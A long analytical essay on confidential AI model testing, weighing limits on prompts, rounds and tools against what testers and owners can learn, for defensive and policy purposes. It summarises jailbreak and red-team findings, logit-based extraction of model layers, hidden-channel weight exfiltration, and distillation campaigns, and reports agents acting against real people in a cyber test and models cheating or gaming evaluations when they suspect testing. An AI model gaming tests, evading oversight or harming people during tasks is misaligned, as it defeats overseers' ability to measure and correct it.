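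The exercise produced findings that neither company had an obvious reason to publicise about its own models. In one OpenAI test of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, whereas OpenAI's models answered more often and made more mistakes. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than Claude to cooperate with simulated misuse.

It required little trust, though. The models were already on sale, so either company could have learned much of this as a customer. Neither handed over weights or let the other's testers into its offices, and each could have read the prompts sent to its own servers. Around the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude over an alleged breach of its terms of service, but said it would still allow access for safety testing. An owner that runs the interface can cut off a rival within minutes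 without going to court, but it has no such remedy against a tester who has already seen an unreleased model and left.

The two companies also had reasons to behave well. Both are American, they expected to deal with each other again, and either could have published an embarrassing account of the other's misconduct. The embedded evaluators are under similar pressure, because an evaluator that leaked a client's secrets would soon lose all its clients.

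### What is left between rival states

Hurel and colleagues exclude testing by government regulators and law enforcement from the RUSI framework, so it does not cover this case. Most of its protections would weaken between rival states. No court could enforce the confidentiality agreement against the other government. The owner could screen the testers, but a loyal official who reports everything to her own government will pass any check for debts or criminal contacts. She also might not fear ending her career with a leak, as a private evaluator would, because her government might promote her for it.

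A continuing relationship could still restrain both sides if they inspect each other, because a state that steals secrets may lose its own right to inspect. Suppose a state values mutual inspection at 10 units a year and expects it to last another five years, so it has 50 units to lose. A secret worth 30 units is then not worth stealing if the other side is sure to notice, but it is if the chance of being caught is below 60%. A tester who merely remembers what she read is very hard to catch. The restraint also weakens as the agreement nears its end, because the state has fewer inspections left to lose.

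If a hostile host cannot tamper with the hardware, an enclave could protect the weights and the prompts without the need for trust. It would not cover interviews, training records or a company's internal messages, which supply much of the information that broad access adds. Two rival states that relied on an enclave would therefore have access closer to the first of the three levels than to what METR had at Anthropic. Yet they need more assurance, because each has to consider that the other may be deliberately deceiving it, and only auditors at the fourth assurance level could rule that out.

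Enclaves might be more useful where the parties already trust each other for most purposes. Anthropic withholds its model's architecture even from METR, but an approved program in an enclave could answer agreed questions about the architecture without revealing it to anyone. A second evaluator could also rerun METR's calculations on the redacted data inside an enclave and publish only whether the results matched. Outsiders would still not see the evidence, but they would no longer have to rely on METR alone for the calculations.

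## What testing loses when time, prompts and rounds are limited

The three positions differ most over how much a tester may do. An approved program can put thousands of prompts to a model, but nobody can react to the answers until it has finished. A confined assessor can react to every answer while her session lasts, and evaluators embedded in a company have weeks or months. These arrangements combine four separate limits that people often confuse:

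- A limit on hours restricts how long testers can work. It mainly affects people, who need time to think.
- A limit on prompts restricts how many messages they can send. A person who gets one answer a minute, as in the padded session described earlier, can send at most 180 in three hours, so a cap of 200 would make no difference to her. An automated attacker inside the enclave might use up the same cap in a few minutes.
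- A limit on rounds restricts how often testers can change course. A round is a batch of prompts that they write before seeing any of its answers, so 200 prompts could make up one round or 200.
- A limit on tools restricts software. It may stop the model from browsing the web or running code, or stop the testers from using programs that generate prompts for them.

### A weakness with three steps

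A limit on rounds can do more damage than a limit on prompts. Suppose a model misbehaves only if a tester takes three steps in the right order, with ten options for each step, so that only one of the 1,000 possible sequences works. The tester can tell from each answer whether the steps so far are right, much as the television chatbot's tester learned where to look from its stray mention of a wedding.

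If a tester has to find the right sequence of three steps, with ten options for each, the number of prompts she needs depends on how many rounds she has. With one round, she must write out all 1,000 sequences to be certain of success, because she can't use one answer to choose the next prompt. With two rounds, she can spend ten prompts finding the first step and then try all 100 combinations of the other two, for a total of 110 prompts. With three rounds, she can find one step at a time, using ten prompts per round, or 30 in total.

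| Rounds allowed | Prompts needed for certainty | Chance of success with 30 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 3% |
| 2 | 110 | 20% |
| 3 | 30 | 100% |

The 20% comes from using ten prompts on the first step and the other 20 on a fifth of the remaining combinations. She could do slightly better by guessing ahead, but the pattern would be the same.

To be certain of finding a weakness with s steps and m options at each, a tester needs mˢ prompts in one round but only m × s prompts over s rounds. With three steps and ten options at each, that is 1,000 prompts in one round or 30 over three rounds. Sending 300 prompts in one round would find the weakness only 30% of the time. A fourth step would raise the totals to 10,000 prompts in one round or 40 over four rounds. An owner who worries about what each answer reveals should therefore limit the number of prompts before limiting the number of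 rounds.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the US government centre CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer, in July 2025. The CAISI team found two software vulnerabilities but at first thought that the product's other protections made them useless to an attacker. After further analysis, the team combined them with an attack on the AI agent itself, and the combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. If the team had been allowed only one round, it might have reported the two vulnerabilities as harmless.

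Other weaknesses may give the tester no sign of progress, for instance because the model meets every wrong sequence with the same refusal. The answers then only rule out sequences she has already tried, and she needs 1,000 prompts to be certain of finding the right one, however many rounds she has. The model's owner can supply the missing sign. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) explains that the company showed government testers the scores their attempts received from its safety classifiers, which are separate programs that try to detect attacks on a model's safeguards. An enclave could release such a score with each answer and reveal little secret information, since the score carries only a few bits.

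A weakness may also need only one step, and then a prepared list that includes the right prompt finds it as well as a live tester would. Real testers often get their next idea from the model's answer rather than starting with ten known options, so rounds are more valuable than the example suggests.

### Behaviour that appears only some of the time

CAISI's finished attack failed about half the time, so anyone who tried it once could easily have concluded that it did not work. If a behaviour has probability p of appearing in each independent run, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For an attack that works half the time, five runs give a 97% chance of at least one success.

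Rare behaviour takes much longer to find. If a model misbehaves in 0.8% of runs, 30 runs have a 21% chance of showing it and 180 runs have a 76% chance. A tester who wants a 95% chance needs 373 runs, because 0.992³⁷³ is just under 0.05. At one answer a minute, that takes more than six hours, even if each run is a single prompt.

The formula assumes that runs are independent, so each one has to start a fresh conversation. A three-hour conversation counts as only one run. The rate also depends on the prompt, so 373 repetitions of a harmless question may reveal nothing about a harmful one.

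If 180 independent runs show no misbehaviour, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate for those prompts is below about 1.7%. A public service handling a million similar requests a day could still produce thousands of failures a day.

A single try can also make a model look safer than it is. Suppose a model refuses a certain harmful request 90% of the time. A red-teamer who tries it once will probably record a refusal and move on, but the chance that the model would refuse ten times in a row is about 35% (0.9¹⁰).

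Repeating a prompt does not require a person, so the tester could use her session to find the most worrying prompts and then leave an approved program to run each one 373 times. The owner would have to allow many more prompts, but nobody would need to read most of the answers.

### How many hours experts need

The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer a range of harmful requests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to jailbreak the first using a publicly known weakness, while the second required a new attack and more than seven hours, roughly 40 times the effort. Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects.

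A three-hour session would have found the universal jailbreak in the first system but probably missed the one in the second. As safeguards improve, a fixed time limit becomes more misleading because more of the remaining faults take longer than the limit to find. UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by then.

The figures come from one comparison, and the institute stresses that progress has been uneven. Some recent systems still fell to basic, widely available attacks, and the same model could be much easier to break on subjects other than biology. The institute also found almost no relationship between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097), so the parties can't use general ability to decide how many hours of testing a model needs. They could set hours separately for each subject and add more whenever the safeguards improve.

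Anthropic has measured effort on a much larger scale. Its 2025 paper *Constitutional Classifiers*, on the safeguard that the government teams later tested, describes a bounty programme with the security company HackerOne. Outsiders tried to find one method that would get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The paper estimates that they spent 4,720 hours in total (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417), equivalent to about 1,570 three-hour sessions. The researchers based the estimate on usage logs and the hours participants reported, and they warn that it may be too high.

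The paper presents the result as a successful defence against universal jailbreaks. However, the government testers, who had much more information about the system, found universal jailbreaks in versions of the same safeguard. The versions differed, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that well-informed testers can find faults that less-informed testers miss in thousands of hours of work.

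A follow-up paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), uses eight target questions. An attack succeeds if the answers score at least half as well as those of a model without safeguards. Participants again reported their own working time. When counting queries, the researchers excluded participants if the classifier had refused 5% or less of their prompts, since they might have been using their access for something other than red-teaming. Evaluators who advertise a number of hours or attempts should state how they counted, because the total can depend heavily on the method.

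A small number of attempts can still be productive early in development. VentureBeat reports that 16 researchers with doctorates relevant to biosafety made 110 attempts against ChatGPT Agent before its launch in 2025, and 16 of those attempts exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. The researchers averaged about seven attempts each, well within any prompt limit an owner is likely to impose.

### Testing, fixing and testing again

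UK AISI's work with OpenAI in 2025 used repeated rounds on a larger scale. From May, the institute attacked prototypes of the safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute attacked again. This continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, with meetings about once a week. UK AISI had versions of the models without some of their usual restrictions, and it could read the reasoning of the programs that monitored conversations. OpenAI also switched off certain protections so the testers could examine the others separately.

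The team submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led to product changes and others to further training of the classifiers. According to OpenAI, UK AISI concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, anyone developing a universal attack would have triggered so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned the account.

Anthropic gave CAISI and UK AISI several successive versions of its classifiers, along with models that ranged from unprotected to fully protected. Testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to stronger defences. The teams were in daily contact at critical times. One of the testers' attacks led Anthropic to redesign the safeguard's architecture rather than patch a single fault. Anthropic concludes that single evaluations are useful, but that sustained work lets outsiders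 learn a system well enough to find more complex weaknesses.

Both accounts come from developers who had reason to present the partnership as a success, and neither includes a comparison with a single long test. In *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, UK AISI confirms one important part of these accounts by crediting the in-depth access it received, including non-public tools and details of the safeguards.

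The timing of testing matters as well as the amount. In September 2026, Anthropic withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from UK AISI's pre-release testing. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out that a later review can still find problems, but that the institute lost the chance to test the model while the developer could still change the safeguards before launch.

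An enclave could support this kind of back-and-forth, with the owner loading each new version through the loader that both sides had already approved. For a company that wants to fix its product, four three-hour sessions with repairs between them would probably be more useful than 12 hours in a row. Repairs would be a problem between rival states, because an owner that wanted to hide a violation could correct only the examples the testers had found. The inspectors would therefore need to finish their work on one unchanged version before telling the owner anything.

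### People against automated attackers

The case for giving people so much time is stronger if they find weaknesses that programs miss. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Attacker Moves Second*, a study of 12 published defences. More than 500 people entered an online contest with cash prizes and tried to make AI agents carry out an attacker's instructions. The organisers did not tell them which defences they might face.

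The researchers could compare people with an automated search on 29 combinations of task, model and defence. A fixed attack from an existing benchmark succeeded on none of them. The search, which used a model to keep improving its prompts, succeeded on 69% within 800 queries. At least one person succeeded on each combination, and the best participant needed as few as 50 queries.

The 100% is the contestants' combined result. The best individual who attempted all 29 combinations succeeded on 75%, only about two combinations more than the search, and the search beat the other two people who attempted them all. Nasr and colleagues add that the contestants put more effort into some combinations than others. The search also had only one attempt at each combination, whereas up to several hundred people worked independently. An owner who admits one tester to an enclave should therefore expect a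 success rate closer to an individual's than to the group's.

Most submissions failed, and only 0.4% succeeded against one pairing of model and defence. If attempts were independent, a tester of average skill would need about 750 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. An evaluator with few prompts should put substantial resources into finding an exceptional tester, or use several testers with different backgrounds.

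Automated attackers have improved since then. Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (2026) reports that, within 48 hours, an Anthropic system looking for vulnerabilities in safety classifiers did better than human participants in 23 of 24 tests. The 2025 contest is therefore no longer good evidence that people have an overall advantage.

Automated attackers weaken the argument for long human sessions much more than the argument for many rounds, because strong ones adapt too. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes auditor agents that change a task, observe the model's response and adjust their next attempt. The government teams working with Anthropic also built a system that turned a weak jailbreak into a universal one by repeatedly improving it. An AI tester of this kind could run thousands of rounds inside the enclave without any person seeing the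 answers. If the parties allowed it only one round, it would lose most of its advantage over a stored list of prompts.

### Limits on tools

A model may be able to do more with tools than in a plain conversation, so testing it without them can make it look safer than it is. UK AISI improved the software around one leading model by refining its instructions and giving it more interactive tools, which raised the model's success rate on a set of cybersecurity tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. With the institute's best software, a model reached a 25% success rate using about 13% of the text it had needed with unoptimised software. A tester limited to a bare chat session could not make these improvements, which would be open to a malicious user.

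Tools also create danger during the test. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute gave AI agents internet access in a cybersecurity evaluation to match what a real attacker would have. In a few runs, agents used it to act against real people. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, tightened controls on internet access and added monitoring during tests.

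Tools that run inside the enclave, such as a search of stored web pages, would avoid this danger. But they would have to be convincing, because a model can detect that it is being tested if a tool is badly simulated.

### Would a model in an enclave suspect a test?

A model without tools receives only text, so it cannot detect the enclave. Ordinary customers of private-inference services also reach their models through enclaves, so an enclave would not by itself indicate a test. But the model might infer that it is being tested from the absence of its usual instructions and tools, or from a stranger's repeated questions about dangerous subjects. If it then behaves differently, a longer session could produce more of the same misleading answers.

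Recent models often raise the possibility that they are being tested. When UK AISI tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model follows its intended goals (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that allow people to monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

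Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the American level within a few months. Two rival states inspecting each other's models could therefore both face models that recognize when they are being tested.

The setting probably affects how often this suspicion arises. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) gave four earlier models the role of research assistant in a simulated AI company. With a realistic set-up, the models were close to chance at telling a test from real use. The newer model's 96% may therefore reflect a less convincing setting, a more perceptive model or both. Neither experiment used a live conversation in an enclave, so they don't show whether a bare session would arouse more suspicion than an ordinary one.

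Suspicion of a test also doesn't always improve a model's behavior. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that in a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, removing signs of test awareness from a model's written reasoning led to more covert rule-breaking, and adding them led to less. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen found the opposite pattern in November 2026, when they compared six OpenAI models in a safety test and in similar real programming work. The models wrote that they were being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, against 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. Yet all six followed warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

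The models' guesses about the test's purpose may explain the difference. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that a model succeeded 61.3% of the time when it correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but 22.8% when it guessed that it was supposed to resist malicious instructions, which called for the opposite behaviour. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match test cases to real ones only approximately. Still, an evaluator can't correct for suspicion by assuming that the model will behave somewhat worse in public.

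Few measurements exist of how evaluation awareness affects models' behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that awareness of a test appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The post criticises Anthropic for not reporting how the behaviour changed. In its risk report, summarised by Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic also accepts that models may recognise tests more often than researchers can detect.

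A simple way to measure the effect is to run the same task with and without a line that calls it a test. peralice (2026) did this over a couple of days in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* and describes the results as very tentative. The line cut cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7% of runs, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

A session could include the same check if it had enough prompts. By the usual statistical standards, about 30 runs of each version of the task would give an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 34% to 7%. Detecting a drop from 57% to 53% would take about 2,400 runs of each. A tester with 180 prompts could therefore detect a drastic change in the model's behaviour caused by suspicion, but could not rule out a smaller one.

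The parties could also try to make the session look ordinary by loading the instructions and tools of the owner's public product. OpenAI replays real conversations for a similar reason, but warns that inconsistent answers from simulated tools can reveal the simulation, and that each generation of models gets better at noticing it. A skilled human tester may be more convincing than a stored scenario because she can begin with everyday requests and answer the model's questions naturally, but this has yet to be tested.

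### Where short sessions and prepared tests do well

Testers can find weak safeguards with little effort by running prepared attacks. In July 2026, the research non-profit FAR.AI combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 expert-guided attacks, and ran them against each of four leading models. It counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area.

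| Model | Found by 1,000 random attacks | Found by 500 expert-guided attacks | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

These figures, from *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), support the use of approved tests. A live tester would have added little to the finding that the safeguards of Grok and Gemini were weak. Experts could also contribute their skill before the session. On Grok, 77% of the expert-guided attacks succeeded, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. But FAR.AI calls its standard a floor, and the results for Claude and GPT don't indicate how long either model would withstand someone who adapted to its answers.

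Long sessions can also bring diminishing returns. The automated search in the 2025 contest had 800 queries for each task but usually made little progress after the first 100 to 200. Nasr and colleagues suspect that several parallel searches would use additional queries better than one longer search. Similarly, a human tester who has worked on one idea for hours may achieve less than a second tester with a new idea. An owner who can offer six hours of testing might therefore get more from two people testing for three hours each.

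Only indirect evidence suggests that limits improve people's work. The contest organisers deducted points for every token in a successful prompt and gave a $200 prize for the shortest one on each challenge, hoping contestants would keep refining their attacks. They did not run a version without the penalty for comparison. Anthropic found that documentation helped government testers concentrate on promising areas instead of searching blindly, which suggests that an owner can make up for some lost testing time by sharing information.

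A fixed limit makes results easier to compare. If every model gets ten hours from testers of similar skill, a regulator can see which ones resist attack longest, much as UK AISI did with its two systems. To keep that advantage without stopping a promising search, the parties could agree beforehand on what earns an extension. For example, a tester who can show part of an attack, such as CAISI's two apparently useless vulnerabilities, would get another session to look for the rest.

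## What a test conversation can reveal to each side

Limits on sessions weaken a test, so an owner who asks for them should be able to say which secret they protect. A cap of 200 prompts adds almost no protection for the weights. It makes copying the model's abilities slower, but it can't stop a tester from remembering one important fact. The evaluator also reveals secrets in the same conversation.

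### Copying the weights through a chat

A model with a trillion one-byte weights takes up about 1 terabyte. A test session of 200 exchanges, each 1,000 tokens long, would produce 800,000 bytes of text, or 0.8 megabytes, at about four bytes per token. Even if every byte of that text were a byte of the weights, copying all the weights would take 1.25 million sessions, or about 2,500 years for a tester who held two sessions every working day.

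An ordinary conversation would not release the weights even at that pace, because a model cannot read out its own weights on request. Someone would have to hide code in the enclave that disguised the weights as answers, and that code could also ignore the limits. Over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, it could send the full terabyte in about two hours and 13 minutes while the tester saw a normal chat. The 2,500-year estimate is therefore reassuring only if both sides have checked that the loader contains no such code.

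Harack and colleagues suggest that a cheat could hide data in the last digits of timestamps or decimal numbers, where an observer would expect noise. In the padded session described earlier, where each answer fills 16 kilobytes whatever its real length, hidden code could also put weights in the unused part. A thief would then need about 350,000 sessions to steal the weights, which is still far too many.

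A speed limit outside the enclave would be a good second defence, because it would work even if the loader was faulty. For example, a simple device on the cable, inspected by both sides, could limit traffic to 100 bytes a second. At that rate, a 1,000-token answer would arrive in 40 seconds, but a terabyte would take more than 300 years.

### How many answers does a copy need?

A competitor can use distillation to gain some of a model's abilities without having its weights. The competitor saves the answers of the stronger model (the teacher) and trains its own model (the student) to reproduce them token by token.

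An owner who admits 20 testers and gives each ten sessions of 200 exchanges allows 40,000 exchanges in all. Anthropic reported much larger numbers in 2026, when it accused several Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models through fraudulent accounts. The figures below come from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) and *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026).

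| Company and period | Exchanges | Compared with 40,000 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, reported in February | Over 150,000 | 4 times |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 10 times |
| Moonshot, reported in February | Over 3.4 million | 85 times |
| Zhipu, 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 85 times |
| DeepSeek, 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 300 times |
| MiniMax, reported in February | Over 13 million | 325 times |
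| Moonshot, May to July | Over 23 million | 575 times |
| Alibaba, May to July | Over 151 million | 3,800 times |

At its peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, the Alibaba campaign would have collected 40,000 in about 20 minutes.

Anthropic made the attributions itself and uses them to argue for export controls. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Anthropic's head of threat intelligence called the rivals' gains "meaningful" and "substantial" in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, but the company could not measure them precisely. Some of the exchanges produced no new training examples. Zhipu, for instance, used most of its own to tidy up answers it had already collected.

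These totals show how much the companies took, but an owner setting a cap needs to know how little would have been enough. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *s1*, using a Gemini model as the teacher. They collected 59,029 questions, many of them in mathematics, and had Gemini write out its reasoning and answer for each one. They discarded badly formatted questions and most of those that either of two open models could already solve. They then picked 1,000 of the remaining questions across 50 subjects, favouring those that had needed long reasoning.

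The student model was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. Training it on the 1,000 examples took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs. Its score on a 30-problem American school mathematics contest from 2024 rose from eight correct answers (26.7%) to 15 (50.0%). A technique that made it think for longer raised the score to 17.

The choice of examples mattered more than their number. A student trained on 1,000 random examples solved 11 problems, and one trained on all 59,000 solved 16. An automatic grader accepted only 53.6% of the chosen Gemini solutions, so the examples did not all have to be correct. But a contest of 30 problems is too small to distinguish reliably between scores of 15 and 16, and more data may help. A DeepSeek model of similar size, trained on 800,000 examples, scored 72.6%.

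Five sessions of 200 exchanges would yield 1,000 examples. Examples from red-teaming would probably be of lower quality, because many answers would be refusals and most would concern dangerous subjects. A tester who spent the sessions on mathematics problems would also stand out in any log. The examples in the experiment contained the teacher's full reasoning. The trained student used about 7,300 tokens of thinking per contest problem at its best score, so a limit of 1,000 tokens would cut such reasoning short.

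The experiment needed 59,029 Gemini answers to select 1,000 from, and the 20 testers could not collect that many. A distiller could collect fewer answers by first using its own models to choose hard questions. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that their student model had already learned to reason in its original training and that the examples only activated the ability. If they are right, a rival with a strong model of its own could gain a lot from a small number of answers.

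Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, but does not say how many fewer. The gains also spread to subjects the exchanges barely covered, including dangerous ones in biology and cybersecurity.

A cap of 40,000 exchanges would therefore prevent copying on Alibaba's scale, but it might not prevent a small, well-planned attempt. To keep the total below 1,000, the owner would have to give each of the 20 testers fewer than 50 prompts, which would leave the testers little chance of finding rare failures, such as the earlier example that needed 373 runs.

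The owner could instead cap the number of answers that people read. Suppose an approved program uses 37,300 of the 40,000 exchanges to run 100 worrying prompts 373 times each, and releases only the number of failures for each prompt. The testers would read at most 2,700 answers, and anyone hoping to train another model on the answers would lose most of the training data.

How much a tester can copy from a model depends on the version as well as the number of answers. According to Anthropic, Zhipu gave up trying to copy Claude Fable's cybersecurity abilities because the safeguards spoiled the results, and its staff switched to models whose safeguards they considered weaker. An owner who lends testers a version without the usual refusals may be giving a dishonest tester a better model to copy than the public can get.

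Testers could also use their sessions to prepare an attack on the public service. Anthropic describes a company that sent more than 12,000 requests, each trying a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning. Most failed, but the company used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. Twenty testers with 40,000 exchanges between them could run the same experiment three times. Their work would look like normal red-teaming until someone used the best technique outside, which they could do by memorizing it.

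### Why owners hide probabilities and reasoning

Next-word probabilities can reveal more about a model's design than its words do. At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score and then converts the scores into probabilities. It computes the scores by multiplying a matrix W, which is its final layer, by a list g of h internal numbers:

scores = W × g

The number h is the model's width, which owners often keep secret. Every list of scores is a combination of the same h columns of W, so after someone has collected about h full lists, each new list is a combination of earlier ones. Counting the independent lists reveals h. Further calculation recovers W, apart from a change of coordinates that leaves the scores the same.

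*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), by Carlini and colleagues, showed that this worked on commercial models. Providers released only the probabilities of the few most likely tokens, but OpenAI's interface also let customers raise or lower the scores of up to 300 tokens of their choice. The researchers raised the scores of unlisted tokens to push them into the top few, read off the probabilities, corrected for the change, and repeated this until they had every score. For under $20, they extracted the final layers of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage.

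With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a width of 8,192, the final layer would contain about 819 million weights, less than 0.1% of a trillion-weight model. But a loader that released the full list of scores for each token in an answer would quickly reveal the width. Nine answers of 1,000 tokens would supply 9,000 lists, more than the 8,192 needed. The owner would have to withhold the scores, because even a very strict cap on prompts would not prevent this.

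OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after learning of the attack. Since then, companies that distil models have put much of their effort into obtaining the reasoning a model writes before its answer, which makes better training material than the answer alone. Anthropic now shows users a summary of Claude's reasoning and returns a coded reference that lets its servers find the full text later in the conversation. Anthropic says that Moonshot saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the full reasoning. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from altering earlier parts of a conversation, which was a common way to make the model reveal its reasoning.

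An enclave should therefore not release such references to the tester's terminal. Withholding the model's reasoning is a harder choice, because evaluators use it to tell whether a model is refusing a task or unable to do it. The parties could approve a program that analyzes the reasoning inside the enclave and reports only "refusing" or "unable". The tester would have to trust the program's classification and would miss any clue that its author had not anticipated.

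### Secrets a tester can remember

Some of the most valuable facts about a model are short enough for a tester to remember and repeat after the test. She can learn that the model solves a kind of problem her own company's models cannot, that it fails at a particular task, or that it knows far more about submarine maintenance than a general assistant would need to. Harack and colleagues warn that even access to a small version of a sensitive model might reveal what its owner designed it for, what it can do and where it is weak.

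One example is a military model that recognises equipment in images. An evaluator could test whether it recognises a particular camouflage pattern. Suppose she shows it 20 photographs of vehicles painted in that pattern, and it finds only two of the vehicles. Her government now knows how it might hide its vehicles from the model owner's forces. She needed only 20 of her 200 prompts, and even a one-bit report that the model had failed would have been enough.

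The owner could check a prepared test for such questions in advance. Harack and colleagues suggest giving neutral countries somewhat more access to private tests to check for abuse. They also propose that the evaluator declare exactly what a test is for, and that the parties then swap some of its questions for public ones with the same purpose. If the test behaves very differently after the swap, the declaration was probably false. A live tester makes up her questions as she goes, so nobody can check them this way. The owner would have to rely on a rule about subjects or on someone reading the prompts during the session.

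A state may also be hiding how little it can do. Harack and colleagues note that an inspection could expose a bluff about a country's power. A model owner who is bluffing could fear a tester who finds nothing impressive as much as one who finds a dangerous ability.

Session limits protect fewer facts of this kind when a model is already on sale, because a rival can study it as a customer. They also don't protect anything the rival's intelligence service already knows. The risk is greatest for unreleased and military models, whose evaluator may need to learn a fact the owner wants to hide, such as whether the model can plan a cyberattack. In the mutual privacy problem, that fact lies in P_M ∩ R_E, and no control can keep it from the evaluator without defeating the purpose of the test.

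### What the prompts reveal about the evaluator

An enclave should prevent the owner from reading a tester's prompts. The owner might still get them by breaking into the enclave, or see some of them in a fault report or in a log opened during a dispute.

An evaluator's prompts could show what she fears. Suppose she asks whether a rival's model can disable one particular make of controller in electricity substations. The question suggests that her country uses this controller and believes it is vulnerable. Prompts can also show what she knows. To judge whether a model has supplied the missing step in a dangerous procedure, she has to know the step herself, and a precise question may reveal it. Her follow-up questions show which answers she considered important.

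In the camouflage test, the evaluator would learn that the model misses the pattern, and an owner who saw the prompts would learn that the evaluator had good photographs of it.

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, warn that tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear abilities involve national security information that could leak to the other country. They also describe how, in the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. The locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. Evaluators could similarly tell a model's owner how they run and score a test while keeping the questions private.

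Anthropic's September report shows how much a model's owner can learn by reading prompts. In one case, a researcher hid the identity of a bacterial toxin and viral proteins and told Claude to keep its descriptions vague. Anthropic could still tell what kinds of toxin and virus the work involved and that it belonged to a national research programme. In another case, an employee of a Chinese technology company believed they were using DeepSeek's model, but DeepSeek had passed the requests on to Claude. Those requests contained the full specifications and strategic objectives of a flagship AI programme.

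Professional red-teamers would be more careful than these users, most of whom had no reason to think Anthropic would examine their work. But the researcher with the toxin did try to hide something, so vague wording is a weak defence.

Decoy questions might work better. A tester could hide each real question among three others on equally plausible subjects, so an owner who obtained the transcript and had no other clues would have a one in four chance of picking the real one. But only 50 of the tester's 200 prompts would then be real questions. She would also have to follow up the decoys as seriously as the real questions, or the owner could tell them apart by where she lost interest.

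### What each control stops

The owner can choose among several controls on the conversation itself, and each has a different cost for the tester.

| Control | What it mainly stops | What can still get out | Cost to the tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on prompts | Large-scale distillation | A small, well-chosen set of answers, and anything she remembers | She misses rare failures and has fewer chances to follow up. |
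| Slower output | Hidden code that sends out weights | Anything in a readable answer | She spends more of the session waiting. |
| Topic limits | Direct questions about a known secret | General abilities, which show in answers on any subject | She cannot follow a lead into a forbidden subject. |
| Hidden probabilities | Reconstruction of the model's width and final layer | Everything the words reveal | She cannot see how close the model came to misbehaving. |
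| Shortened answers | Copying of long reasoning and finished work | Short facts about abilities and weaknesses | She cannot judge long tasks and may lose revealing details. |

Slowing output does little to prevent distillation, because 20 testers each receiving one answer a minute could still collect 40,000 answers in about 33 hours. A speed limit is worth having because it would slow any theft of the weights, and a limit of 100 bytes a second would hardly inconvenience a tester who reads every answer.

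Topic limits work best when the owner can name its secret precisely. A ban on images of military vehicles would block the camouflage test but still let a tester ask about biological weapons. It would not stop a competitor from using answers on permitted subjects to copy the model's general reasoning. A broader ban could exclude the subjects that most need testing.

Shortening answers can remove clues that human testers are good at noticing. If the loader had cut off the television chatbot's refusal after the first few words, the tester would not have seen its remark about the wedding. Short answers also make it hard to judge whether a model could complete a long, dangerous task, because the rest of an answer may be useless even if it starts well.

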